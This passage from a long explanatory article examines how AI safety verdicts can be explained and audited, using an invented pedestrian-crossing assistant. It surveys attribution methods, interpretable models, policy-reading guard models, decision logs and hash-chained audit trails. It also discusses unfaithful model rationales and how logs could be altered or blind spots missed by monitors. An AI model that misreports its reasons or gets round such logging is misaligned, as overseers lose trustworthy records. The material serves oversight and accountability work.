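The car also gets 45 in every model. Someone who reads "light: 45" will expect a green light to lower the danger from 90 to 45 and change the answer to "Yes". This is true only of Model C, where each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other. In Model A, either hazard alone is enough to produce the full danger, so it stays at 90. In Model B, there is danger only when both hazards are present, so it falls to 0. The scores are correct by the formula in all three models, but they don't show how the light and the car interact.

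Feature scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a green light with a car already approaching, Model A's output is 90 before and after the light turns red. Both scores are then 0, although neither the model nor its verdict has changed. SHAP usually averages over a sample of other cases instead of using one baseline, but its scores depend on that sample in the same way.

### When the features are words or patches

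A bank can replace an applicant's income with other applicants' incomes, but it is much less clear what should replace a patch of a photograph. Programs use grey, black, blur or generated content, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that tests of heat maps are sensitive to the replacement and to the size of the patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan got different results with grey and blur on one dataset. Covering the region that a radiologist had marked changed a specialist model's score by 0.57 more than covering a random region when they used grey, and by 0.69 more when they used blur.

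The altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. Covering a traffic light with a grey square leaves a grey square on a pole, which differs from a street that has no traffic light. Deleting "beyond" from "Can I stand beyond the railing?" leaves "Can I stand the railing?" If the verdict changes, the model may have reacted to the strange input rather than to the missing information.

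Exact Shapley scores can also be impractical to compute, because they need the model's output for every combination of features. That takes four runs for the light and the car, but 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, for 256 patches. Practical tools therefore estimate the scores from a sample of combinations.

Scoring each part of an input separately can also miss what makes it unsafe. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that popular heat maps leave out interactions between image and text, and they propose scoring those as well. In SSU-Bench the danger comes entirely from such interactions, since the cliff and the word "beyond" are each harmless alone.

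### Scoring whole objects in traffic

Scoring whole objects as features takes less computation and makes the scores easier to read. PixelSHAP, which Goldshmidt (2025) introduced in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, uses a detector to find the objects in an image. It then covers them in different combinations, asks the VLM the same question each time, and calculates Shapley scores from how similar the new answers are to the original. PixelSHAP covers a rectangle around each object, because covering only the area within the object's outline would leave a silhouette that the model may recognise, and then restores any neighbouring objects inside the rectangle.

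*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) tests PixelSHAP on 250 driving images. Annotators picked an object in each image and wrote a question that required looking at it. The method's top-ranked object matched theirs in 64% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 49% for the small open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Choosing the largest object matched theirs in 38% of cases. Each image took 35 to 65 seconds to analyse, and the method worked less well on images with more than 15 objects.

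This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model based its answer on the wrong car and PixelSHAP correctly identified that car, the test would count PixelSHAP's result as an error. PixelSHAP also can't separate the effect of a light from the effect of its colour, because it hides the light instead of turning it green. Goldshmidt leaves colour and other attributes to future work.

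Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured the effect on a planned path instead. They used an image generator to remove about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes, and ran the driving model Alpamayo 1 on each version. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Where a program could identify the light's colour, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23.

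The averages are sensible, but the results for single objects were unstable. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Removing an object moved the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Panda and colleagues conclude that patterns across classes of object are reliable but attributions to single objects are not. Part of the instability may come from the set-up, since they blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. Even so, crash investigators should not rely on one such ranking, because they usually need to know about one object in one scene.

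### Counterfactuals and the reasons that remain

A counterfactual is easier to act on than a score, but even a true one can mislead. In Model A, "The answer is no because the light is red" is correct. Yet a person who waits for green and asks again will get another "No", because the car alone is enough to produce that answer.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied this failure in explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests a rule system had denied. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model mentions only the assets. If the family reduces them and reapplies, the system denies the request again because of the home.

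The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules. In six of the seven, when there were several reasons for denial, fixing only one correctly stated reason almost never helped. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person denied even if they acted on the explanation. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct found these failures no better than chance, but a strong language model could often spot them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The most capable models gave usable explanations in 92% to 99% of cases.

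Arunkumar could calculate every reason for a denial because the rules were explicit and there were few possible cases. Nobody can list every reason behind a VLM's verdict on a photograph, but an auditor can test the obvious ones separately and together by editing the photograph to turn the light green, remove the car, or do both. If the edit changes only what it is meant to and the model's answer is stable, a tested counterfactual is the most reliable of these tools for explaining a single verdict, because its result is an observed fact about the model.

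### From one case to its neighbours

Someone who receives an explanation usually wants to know how the model would behave beyond one edited image, for example if the car were a little nearer or the light a little dimmer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation of one case supports any conclusion about others. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the verdict alone had left possible.

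They prove that for sufficiently complex functions, common explanations fail this test, including SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals and gradients (the measures of sensitivity behind many heat maps). The proof works by altering a complex function in places so small that they miss every case on a given list. The altered function produces the required explanation and gives the same answers as before on the list. A reader therefore can't reliably infer from the explanation how the function treats nearby cases. Collecting a thousand explanations does not help, because the same kind of alteration works for each of them.

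There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to know that the function is simple, for example that it is a shallow decision tree or that its sensitivity cannot change abruptly. The other is to find a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer case must then have the original verdict. The search programs used in practice do not give this guarantee.

The theorem covers only conclusions that are certain. It does not show that a model's verdicts on similar cases usually differ, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to later work. They prove the result for tabular data and leave text and language models open, but there is little reason to expect a VLM to be easier to explain. A good VLM has to reverse its verdict when a small light turns from green to red, so its users cannot assume that similar images get the same verdict.

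### What an Explanation Card contains

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. Its loan card is for an applicant whom a model refused because she has no savings. The card's advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks, the currency in the old dataset. This will work as long as her savings are above that amount and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also describes the similar applicants who would get the same refusal and advice. The model is a decision tree, so a program can read these limits directly from its branches.

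The diagnosis card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. It defines a region from the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, including men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. For each feature, the card plots these patients' SHAP values. Dotted lines around the plot show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when a program varies only that feature. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the feature's approximate effect. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning against that reading. In one example, the SHAP values appeared to rise with age, yet making the patient older lowered the predicted risk.

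The cards shift the work of interpretation to the provider, who has to run the extra checks and write down which conclusions follow. The applicant doesn't need to know what a counterfactual is, and a misleading plot comes with a warning. Günther and colleagues also think the cards could help companies meet transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, but they have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. The dotted lines are weaker than the loan card's limits because they cover the 50 patients, not everyone who might fall within the region.

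### A card for the crossing assistant

The published cards are for tabular data, where features such as age and savings are already in separate columns. A photograph does not list features such as the colour of the light separately, so the provider of the crossing assistant would first have to choose conditions that a user can recognise, then make realistic images that vary them separately and together.

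Three states of the light, four distances to the nearest car and three levels of daylight give 36 images. Five wordings of the question make 180 tests, and ten repeats of each make 1,800 queries. An invented card for the kerb photograph might then read:

> The assistant answered "yes". It gave the same answer with a red light, a green light and no light, so its answer is not evidence that the signal allows you to cross. It usually answered "no" when a car was closer than 20 metres. We did not test rain or darkness.

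Unlike a decision tree, a VLM has no branches from which to read exact limits, so the card would have to report test results. If 300 randomly chosen variations all get the same verdict, the provider can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such variations would get a different one. This result applies only to the kinds of variation the provider sampled, and it doesn't guarantee the verdict for any particular street. The card would also have to name the model version.

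Nobody could run 1,800 queries or read a card while waiting to cross. The provider would have to prepare cards for common types of scene before release, or an investigator could make one after an accident if the provider had kept the photograph and the model.

### Finding bugs

These tools are much easier to justify in development, because an engineer can treat their output as a lead and test it. *TuringPAI* (2026) does something similar with two versions of its own driving model, mapping which pixels influenced the planned path in each. Both versions highlighted cars, cyclists and signals, but one put less weight on sky and buildings. The paper presents this as a qualitative comparison of selected scenes, which an engineer could follow up with the object-removal test that Manalu and colleagues used.

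Heat maps can also help correct a model's errors. With *AnswerMap*, giving the model a close-up of the hottest region corrected half of its wrong answers. Günther and colleagues also accept this kind of use, since an occasional false conclusion may do little harm in data exploration or debugging.

Suppose PixelSHAP ranks a shop sign above the traffic light in hundreds of crossing photographs. The engineers can spend an afternoon editing out the signs, running the assistant again and counting how many answers change. If many do, they have found a fault they can try to fix and a set of photographs for checking the next version.

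## Can a safety judgement be built from steps that a person can check?

Heat maps, scores and counterfactuals are used to examine a finished model's verdict afterwards. A developer can instead build a system whose verdict comes from steps that a person can read. Researchers have argued for years about whether this is worth doing, because the readable system may be wrong more often.

### The case for readable models

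Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanations match the model in 90% of cases, someone reading one of them can't tell whether it is among the 10% that don't.

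Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, and a defendant could check those rules by hand. COMPAS also does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Some judges may not know this, but anyone reading the three rules would notice such a gap.

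Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. On tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income, simple and complex models usually do about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

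The argument is weaker for photographs, which have no such columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

### The case for tested accuracy

The best counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a convincing theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a good test is better evidence than a good explanation, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is readable will miss diseases that the other model would have caught.

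Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of opaque models reply that the network was right about who died under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care most. Testing the network on that question could have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to check asthma patients separately, whereas a person reading a model's weights can notice a problem they weren't looking for.

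Opaque systems have become much more accurate since these arguments began. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. In the study, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% and they scored 47%.

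Gaps this large make it hard to reject a system only because nobody can explain it. But the study compared the system with physicians, not with a readable model, so it does not show that an opaque model was needed to reach that accuracy. Justifying an opaque system by its accuracy would also require a trial with real patients against the usual standard of care, and this study used simulated cases.

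In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This is a sound practical reason, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the doctor ignores it. But clinicians may also prefer a system whose explanations are merely plausible, so their preference is not evidence that they understand it.

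### The human standard

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, proposes holding models to the standard that people already meet. A loan officer who refuses a mortgage can name the main reasons, such as a low credit score and high debts, and describe the procedure and data she used. She can't calculate how much her view of the economy contributed, and nobody expects her to. Requiring a full account of a model's inner workings would therefore set a higher standard for the model than for the officer.

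This is a reasonable target, but it requires a model to be able to name its main reasons. Debevoise accepts that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate, but then imagines a CV-screening tool that can identify the two factors that most influenced its decision. Planted-cue tests show that developers can't assume a model can do this. People misreport their reasons too, but a court can question a loan officer and her employer can dismiss her. A system that meets the human standard needs some other assurance that the reasons it gives produced the verdict, and several designs try to provide it.

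### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates which named features, called concepts, are present in an image, then calculates its verdict from those estimates. Designers usually list the concepts in advance. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that the model may be less accurate if the right answer depends on something missing from the list.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from an existing opaque model instead. They worked at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan. Their method has four steps:

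1. A sparse autoencoder splits the opaque model's internal activity into separate features.
2. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that do not, and gives the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in each of up to 1,000 images.
4. The researchers use these labels to train a layer that detects the concepts, then train a final layer that adds them up.

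The final layer is simple enough to check by hand:

contribution of a concept to a diagnosis = strength of the concept × its weight for that diagnosis

For one image of a skin lesion, the model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, after detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist who found no such nests in the image would know which concept to correct.

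To keep explanations short, the researchers counted how many concepts make up 95% of the total contribution. For example, if five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is three. They compared the methods at an average count of five. A single prediction may use more than five concepts, and concepts outside the count still contribute a little. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* instead describes five as a limit for each prediction.

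| Correct answers | Opaque model | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The readable version made about 100 more mistakes on the roughly 1,500 skin images in the test, but it still beat every earlier concept bottleneck in the comparison. This method has not eliminated the loss of accuracy for images, though Rudin may be right that the loss is not inevitable.

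The explanations can also be incomplete because of *leakage*, where a concept's score carries information unrelated to its name. De Santis and colleagues tested for this by replacing the concepts with random words. One earlier method still came close to the opaque model's accuracy on birds using only one or two random words per prediction. That method had looked for each concept only in pictures of particular species, so a detector called "yellow legs" could end up detecting one species instead. In the new method, real concepts did better than random words when explanations contained three to five concepts, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten or more.

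How the model detects each concept also remains opaque. The skin model may have a readable rule about ovoid nests, but nobody can read how it detects the nests. This design reduces accuracy, yet it gives a patient a checkable account of only the last step.

### Classifiers that read the rule

In content moderation, the natural steps are the rules. A conventional guard model learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to these rules, but it never receives the rules themselves. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a model that receives the written policy together with the message, then writes a chain of thought and a decision. A platform can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

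OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends asking the model for the identifier of each broken rule and a one- or two-sentence rationale. In its example, the model cites rules H2.d and H2.f because a message compares a protected group to animals. A user whose post is removed can look up the cited rule and argue that it does not apply, without knowing anything about neural networks.

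But the citation may be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger model was correct in 46.3% of cases. OpenAI also warns that the chains of thought can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the given policy. For some tasks, a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples is more accurate.

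The original models read only text, but later guards extend the approach. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Nvidia model that also judges images and can follow custom policies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that is also given its policy when it is used, and notes that guards trained on one fixed policy can perform worse when the rules change.

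A model can correctly detect a violation but fail to list exactly which rules were broken. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that checks records of what AI agents have done. Half of the 1,000 test records broke at least one rule. The largest version of the model correctly decided whether there was a violation in 89.5% of records, but gave the exact list of broken rules in only 77.1%. The 124 records that make up the difference were all violations, because a record that breaks no rule has an empty list. The model caught 411 of the 500 violations, so its list was incomplete or included a wrong rule for 30% of those it caught. Training rewarded correct lists but did not check whether the accompanying explanation was true.

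### One rule at a time

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder rules in *SafePyramid*, pairing each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest policies use invented concepts that no model could know from training. The models read either the whole policy or one rule at a time. The table gives the share of cases in which a model identified exactly the rules that were broken.

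| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A common mistake was to match a keyword without checking the context, for example by treating a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed. When judging whether an exception applied, models often relied on one phrase that fit the exception and missed evidence that it did not apply.

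Asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions. Part of this gain may come from the researchers organising the relevant parts of the policy for each question. Splitting up the independent rules lowered GPT-5.5's score. Other language models wrote and labelled the cases. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed, but some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The results still suggest that smaller guards have more trouble combining rules than applying each one, and ordinary code can do some of the combining.

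### A decomposed check at the kerb

A decomposed check asks a model separate, narrow questions and leaves the verdict to ordinary code. For "Can I cross now?", the provider could start with the light:

1. Perception: "Is the light red?" The VLM answers yes, no or unclear from the photograph.
2. Rule: "Does the rule forbid crossing on red?" The answer comes from a table of local traffic rules that a person has checked.
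3. Action: the code combines the two answers.

```
if light_is_red == "yes" and crossing_on_red == "forbidden":
    answer = "No, the light is red"
elif light_is_red == "unclear":
    answer = "I can't tell"
else:
    continue to the next check
```

The rule question does not depend on the photograph, so a person can answer it once for each country. The model could answer it too, but there is little reason to use it for this.

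The code uses only these answers, so "No, the light is red" is a faithful account of how it reached the verdict. Anyone can change a "yes" to "no" and run the code again. If the code runs all the checks before answering, it can also list every reason to wait, not just the first. The design is also suited to the weakness found in SSU-Bench, where models often detected a hazard when asked about it but still judged the scene safe. However, the researchers already knew which hazard to ask about.

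The next question, "Is a vehicle approaching?", is hard to answer from one photograph, which doesn't show speed or anything behind the camera. The provider could miss this problem if the model gave only a single verdict. To address it, the provider would have to use video or limit the answer to "The light is green, but check for traffic."

Some errors become easy to find in a decomposed check, and others do not:

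| Error | What the stored answers show | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM reports that a red light is not red | "Is the light red?" "No" | Compare the answer with the photograph |
| The table has no rule for a flashing light | The light is not red, and no rule applies | Read the table and notice the gap |
| An electric scooter is coming, but no question covers scooters | Every answer is correct | Notice the scooter in the photograph, or learn of it after an accident |

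Only someone who has the photograph can see that the perception is wrong. The user at the kerb may have poor sight and be unable to check the light. The scooter missing from the list is the more serious problem, because a complete set of correct answers makes the verdict look better supported than it is.

Adding questions covers more hazards but also raises more false alarms. If each question wrongly reports a hazard in 2% of safe scenes, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm is:

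1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With 20 questions, users will hear "No" at about 33% of safe crossings and will soon stop listening. Some hazards also come from combinations that no single question covers, such as a green light and an ambulance that will not stop.

The provider could therefore keep the VLM's overall verdict as a veto. The assistant would say "yes" only if every listed check passed and the VLM also judged the whole scene safe. This preserves some of the VLM's ability to notice hazards that nobody listed. The assistant would sometimes say "no" without a checkable reason, but at a kerb that is easier to accept than an unexplained "yes".

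Such a system would also help the provider improve the list. Engineers could collect the photographs that passed every check but that the VLM flagged as unsafe, and have a person look at each one. Some would be false alarms, but in others the person would find the scooter, and the engineers could add a question about it to the list.

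## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

A reviewer can compare the assistant's answers with the photograph only if someone kept both. An investigator would also need earlier information, such as who approved the system's release and which test results they had seen. That information belongs in an audit trail covering the system from training to daily use, kept alongside the decision record for each judgement.

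### The life of a system

Ojewale and colleagues list what an audit trail should contain at each stage. The right-hand column of the table applies their list to the crossing assistant, with invented entries.

| Stage | What the trail records | Crossing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Data sources and licences, filtering, training settings, tests, release decision | The first company releases its VLM under terms that exclude street navigation |
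| Choosing a base model | Exact version, terms of use, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner | The provider's product manager accepts those terms on 3 March |
| Adapting and testing | Versions of data and prompts, test results, who authorised release and on what conditions | The team tests 400 crossings, all in daylight |
| Deployment | Which version was live, where and when, its prompts, settings and filters, and who could change them | Version 4.2 reaches the charity's clients on 1 September |
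| Operation | Complaints, incidents, regular checks, fixes, updates | Two users report missed red lights on 20 September |

Engineering teams already log much of the technical information. Ojewale and colleagues add human decisions to the same log, as events with a named owner, a reason and a scope. An approval permits an action, such as a release. A waiver allows someone to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that the company has a licence for its data.

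Suppose the provider's trail contains the waiver "Release without night tests until 1 December". This might be the most valuable entry for a court because it shows that a particular person knew about the gap in testing and accepted it, which also gives people a reason to avoid writing such entries.

The proposed architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the training software, the release process and the live service send an event whenever something changes, and people enter their decisions through a short form. The storage layer only ever adds events. In the use layer, an auditor filters the events by model, dataset or deployment and gets a timeline. Every event has the same core fields, and an industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval that covers each deployment before it goes ahead.

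Ojewale and colleagues also published a small Python library that does this for common training and web-service tools. They call its overhead modest but give no measurements, and their two worked examples are hypothetical.

In the case about late follow-up of abnormal test results, the vendor's entries would show which notes it trained the model on and how often drafts left out a follow-up step during testing. The hospital's entries would show when each unit got the model, when anyone changed a template, and whether clinicians had to review the drafts. If the delays began a week after a template change, the reviewers could start by examining that change. They would still have to read the patients' charts because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail gives the order of events but not their causes.

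### One judgement

The provider's audit trail could show that version 4.2 was live at 17:42, but not what it answered. In October 2026 Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, described a log for single judgements. Their system surrounds a small language model with four decisions: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether retrieved documents can support an answer, and whether to release the answer. Each decision leaves an entry in a "Decision Trace" with these parts:

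- Responsibility: which of the four decisions this was.
- Policy: the rule, threshold or classifier verdict that governed it.
- Evidence: what the system consulted, such as matched phrases, retrieved passages or scores.
- Outcome: for example admit or reject, release or block.
- Context: the request's number, the time and technical details.

The log records "pass" decisions as well as blocks. This matters for safety judgements because a missed danger is always a pass. A company that logged only interventions would have no entry for the "yes" at the kerb, since no safeguard blocked it.

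Pass entries can explain little, though. One published sample, for the question "What is the capital of France?", has an empty rule field, and the main reason it gives for passing the question is that a moderation step labelled it safe. If the system had missed a dangerous input, an entry like this would show which step failed but give little idea of why.

A record needs to include what the system did after each admission decision, as well as the decision itself. Zhou and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but one of their experiments supports it. They let the admission check run and log its rejections as usual, but allowed rejected requests to continue. The share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.5% to 46.0%. An auditor who had only the logged admission decisions could not have told this set-up from one that blocked rejected requests.

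When tested as a whole, the system mishandled 102 of 600 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues argue that the traces help locate the stage where each failure occurred, but they don't report how often this worked and didn't test whether human auditors could use them.

### A decision record for the kerb

The crossing assistant needs a longer record than SAFESHIELD does, because it judges a photograph and several organisations are responsible for it. All the entries below are invented, and the scores come from the earlier worked example.

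| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 2, 14 October 2026, 17:42:08 | What happened |
| Image | The photograph as it reached the model, after resizing | What happened, why |
| Text | "Can I cross now?", all earlier messages, and the provider's hidden instructions (version 12) | What happened, why |
| Model | Version 4.2, with a hash of its weights | What happened, why |
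| Serving set-up | Server program, type of processor, number format, batch size | Why (for an exact rerun) |
| Sampling | Temperature 0 | Why (for an exact rerun) |
| Scores | "Yes" 21.3, "No" 19.8 | Why (how close the verdict was) |
| Output | "Yes, the road is clear in both directions." | What happened |
| Safeguards | Content filter: pass. No separate check of the light | What happened, who must answer |
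| Action | The app read the answer aloud at 17:42:10, and the phone's sensors registered walking at 17:42:12 | What happened |
| Organisations | Maker of the VLM, provider, charity | Who must answer |
| Approval | Event 8841 in the audit trail: the product manager released version 4.2 with a waiver for night tests | Who must answer |
| Hashes | Those of the previous record and of this one | Whether anyone changed the record later |

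The recorded image has to be the resized one that the model received. The original on the phone may show a clear red light where the resized one shows a reddish smudge, and an investigator with only the original would blame the wrong part of the system. The text field has to contain the whole conversation, because an earlier message such as "My brother says it's fine to go" could have affected the model's judgement.

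The fields marked "why" do not explain the verdict but make experiments on it possible, and the output field may preserve an unfaithful reason.

### Chained hashes

After an accident, the provider has an obvious motive to change record 2 from "yes" to "no". A hash chain is a cheap way to expose this. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. The library from Ojewale and colleagues uses the function SHA-256 and includes the previous code in each new calculation:

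hash of an entry = SHA-256(entry + hash of the previous entry)

A toy version is easy to check by hand. Each answer's value is the sum of its letters' places in the alphabet, so NO is 14 + 15 = 29 and YES is 25 + 5 + 19 = 49. Each hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash + the answer's value), with 0 as the previous hash for the first answer.

| Entry | Answer | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
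| 1 | NO | 7 × 0 + 29 = 29 | 29 |
| 2 | YES | 7 × 29 + 49 = 252 | 52 |
| 3 | NO | 7 × 52 + 29 = 393 | 93 |

If someone changes entry 2 to NO, its hash should be 32 (from 7 × 29 + 29 = 232), but the log still contains 52. If they also replace the 52 with 32, entry 3's hash should be 53, but the log still contains 93. They would have to recalculate every later hash, and anyone who had copied down the 93 would notice. This toy example has only 100 possible hashes, so some forgeries would fit by luck, whereas SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes.

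A company that controls the whole log can recalculate every hash in moments, so the chain gives little protection unless someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an outside timestamping service, or a digital signature from each organisation that writes to the log. They also write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has cut the log short. For the newest entries, this holds only if an outsider has the latest hash, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain if entry 3 is deleted.

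A chain also can't show that an entry was never made. If the logging program had crashed during the second question, the log would contain NO and NO with the hashes 29 and 32, and it would pass the check. The check would also miss an entry that was false from the start, such as a wrong version number. Detecting these errors requires other records. The app could number each question on the phone before sending it, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and the phone could keep its own copy of each answer.

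### Why a rerun can give a different verdict

With a complete and unaltered record, an engineer can send the same photograph to the same model again, but the verdict may still differ.

The simplest is sampling. Most assistants choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how much chance is involved. With z again as the gap between the scores of "Yes" and "No", the earlier formula becomes:

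P("Yes") = sigmoid(z / T)

At the kerb, z was 1.5. With T = 1, the model would answer "Yes" in 82% of reruns and contradict the log by answering "No" in the other 18%. With T = 0.5, it would answer "No" 5% of the time, and with T = 0 the program always picks the higher-scoring token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models flipped between refusing and complying with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and still 5.1% at temperature 0.

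The flips at temperature 0 are surprising, because that setting should remove chance. One known cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, the score of "Yes" is 10.1, and the score of "No" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the computer adds the contributions to 10.0 one at a time, each result rounds back to 10.0 and "Yes" scores higher. If it adds the four contributions together first, they make 0.16, the total rounds to 10.2, and "No" scores higher.

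- Starting with the large number: 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The other three contributions vanish in the same way, so "No" scores 10.0 and the answer is "Yes".
- Starting with the small numbers: 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. The answer is "No".

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of addition changes from one run to the next. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its programs split up the sums differently for large and small batches. The answer at the kerb can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Many engineers had instead blamed the thousands of small processors on a graphics chip, which can finish in any order, but the operations that a language model normally uses give identical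 results when the chip repeats exactly the same work.

A large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" across 1,000 runs at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the programs running the model were made to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

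Outputs can vary even without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single request on its own and still got different texts on one type of chip, until they switched off one of the chip's standard programs. In one case, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the order of two tokens.

### How often rounding changes a verdict

Rounding rarely changes a short answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 single-token choices by a small model, each made once alone and once in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

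In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) studied refusals in three small models, where automatic scoring suggested that batching had changed 0.51% of the safety results. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected cases and found that only 17 were real, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were the same refusal in different words. Across a wider set of 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, 22 flipped again under normal batching and none did with a fixed order of addition. The same problem occurs in tool use, where Qi and colleagues report that a model issued a different command for 2 of 188 requests when only the batch changed.

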